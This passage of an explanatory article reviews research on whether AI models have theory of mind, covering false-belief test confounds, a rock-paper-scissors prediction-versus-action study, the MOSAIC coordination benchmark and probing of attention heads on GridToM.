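Hu and colleagues describe several ways a model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of understanding. A harder version of a task usually makes extra demands, such as following a longer story or knowing some physics, and these may cause the failure. The wording can also mislead. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may assume the writer mentioned this for a reason and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, although models did worse still. Psychologists have had the same problem with children, some of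 whom fail a standard false-belief task but show some understanding in a simpler version.

This defence can excuse any failure, but researchers can test it. They can keep the format and remove the need to think about another mind, as in the floor controls for the Director Task. They can also keep the inference and change the format, as in the two versions of that task, on which GPT-5.5 performed very differently.

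Kosinski points out that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind. This is true, but it isn't a reason to think the model has it. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach researchers use with animals, who can't explain themselves either. These researchers rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and gradually build a case from different kinds of evidence. A well-known rule in the field is to prefer the simpler explanation where possible, but Pang and colleagues warn that researchers can also go wrong by overlooking associative learning.

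The purpose of the test determines how much allowance to make for its format. A scientist who wants to know what a model can do should remove distracting wording. A company about to put the model in a household robot should probably keep that wording, because the robot's owners will also phrase things badly.

### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

A robot might correctly say that the man in the fish tank is moving his fish, and still bring him a frying pan. Riemer and colleagues argue that nearly all theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models would fail to detect this problem. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. With people, we assume that anyone who can predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction.

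Text-only models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. In response to a separate prompt, they also predicted the opponent's next move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play would average 0 and perfect play 1. The points in the table come from the published gaps between each model's result and perfect play.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points per round | Points per round if it had acted on its predictions |
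|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played no better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, nearly always won, although its stated predictions were often wrong. A model can have either ability without the other, so the order of the ladder isn't strict.

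The simple program predicts and adapts very well, even though it learns from the last round and from counts of past moves and has no concept of a mind. Success in this game is therefore not evidence of theory of mind in any rich sense. Some of the failures may also have little to do with understanding minds. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, it still averaged only about 0.76 points, so part of its difficulty was in choosing the winning reply.

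These are older models, but O-IN-Bench showed a similar gap in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was much better at recognising requests than at giving suitable help.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether VLMs could turn social reasoning into coordinated action. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, two characters share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One character knows which one and has to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze and facial expression. The two also have a short spoken exchange every third round. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the uninformed character opens.

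They tested 11 VLMs with up to 15 billion parameters, in 200 games each. (The paper's conclusion mentions 16 models, but the paper lists only 13, including two that aren't VLMs.) Most failed to give clear signals. One of the best, the 14-billion-parameter InternVL, generally moved and looked towards the right box when it was supposed to help. But the uninformed character's choice was almost unrelated to these signals. Ignoring a rival's signals might be sensible, but this character ignored a helper's too. Several other models tended to choose the same box whatever their partner did.

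A hybrid system from the same research group, with a separate component for tracking beliefs, succeeded in all conditions. This shows that the game is playable, but it doesn't show that a VLM needs such a component.

The title claims more than the results support. Showing belief without behaviour requires evidence that the models had the right beliefs about their partners, and none of MOSAIC's main measures tests this. Some models could hardly control their characters. With three of them, the uninformed character ended more than half of the games equally far from both boxes. No people played the game, so we don't know how readable the signals were. The study also included none of the leading models. The results show that small open VLMs can't yet do this task, but not whether they fail at inferring, signalling or moving.

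### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs and goals in a model's internal activity. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for beliefs using GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with text about two characters in a simple grid of rooms. The stories come in matched pairs that differ in whether the main character has a true belief because it can see what happens through an open door, or a false one because the door is closed.

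The models' answers show why the pairs are necessary. GPT-4o got every false-belief question right, slightly better than people, but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions. It apparently answered as if the character were always mistaken. When it received the video without the text, its accuracy rose to 69.6% on true beliefs but fell to 30.4% on false ones, and it got both versions right in only 5.6% of pairs. Removing the text had mostly changed which answer GPT-4o tended to give, rather than revealing a hidden ability.

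The researchers then examined two small open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, components that pass information between different parts of the input. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity whether a statement about the character's belief is correct. Probes on many heads in the middle and later layers were accurate.

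A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right in only 0.8% of pairs, although probes could read the correct answer from its activity. So the researchers shifted the activity of the most informative attention heads in the direction the probes associated with correct beliefs. LLaVA-Next-Video then got both versions right in 22.0% of pairs, compared with 99.8% for people.

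This is evidence that the activity affects the model's answers, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing would get both versions right about 25% of the time, while a model that gives the same answer to both would score zero. The intervention may mainly have stopped LLaVA-Next-Video from giving the same answer to both. The figures for Qwen2-VL are inconsistent. After the intervention, it reportedly got 60.4% of true-belief and 97.4% of false-belief questions right, which would mean it got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper gives 31.2%. The numbers may come from different settings, or one of them may be wrong.

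It is also unclear whether the probes detected beliefs. In GridToM, what a character believes depends on whether a door was open, so the activity might represent only the door and what was visible through it. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers using such methods need a theory to decide what would count as a belief or a goal inside a model. They suggest looking for the quantities that inverse planning uses, such as beliefs, desires and goals.

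GridToM tests beliefs in a toy world, not intentions in photographs. A comparable study of intentions could start with matched pictures, like the IntentQA examples of someone pointing at a cup during a meal and at one in a sink. Researchers could train a probe on many such pairs, then try it on the woman with the noodles to see whether it generalized beyond cups. They could then alter the model's internal activity to indicate that she wanted to cool herself. If only the model's choice of option changed, they might have found only how it encodes that option. If the model also predicted that she would turn the fan towards her face, they would have better evidence that it represents her goal.
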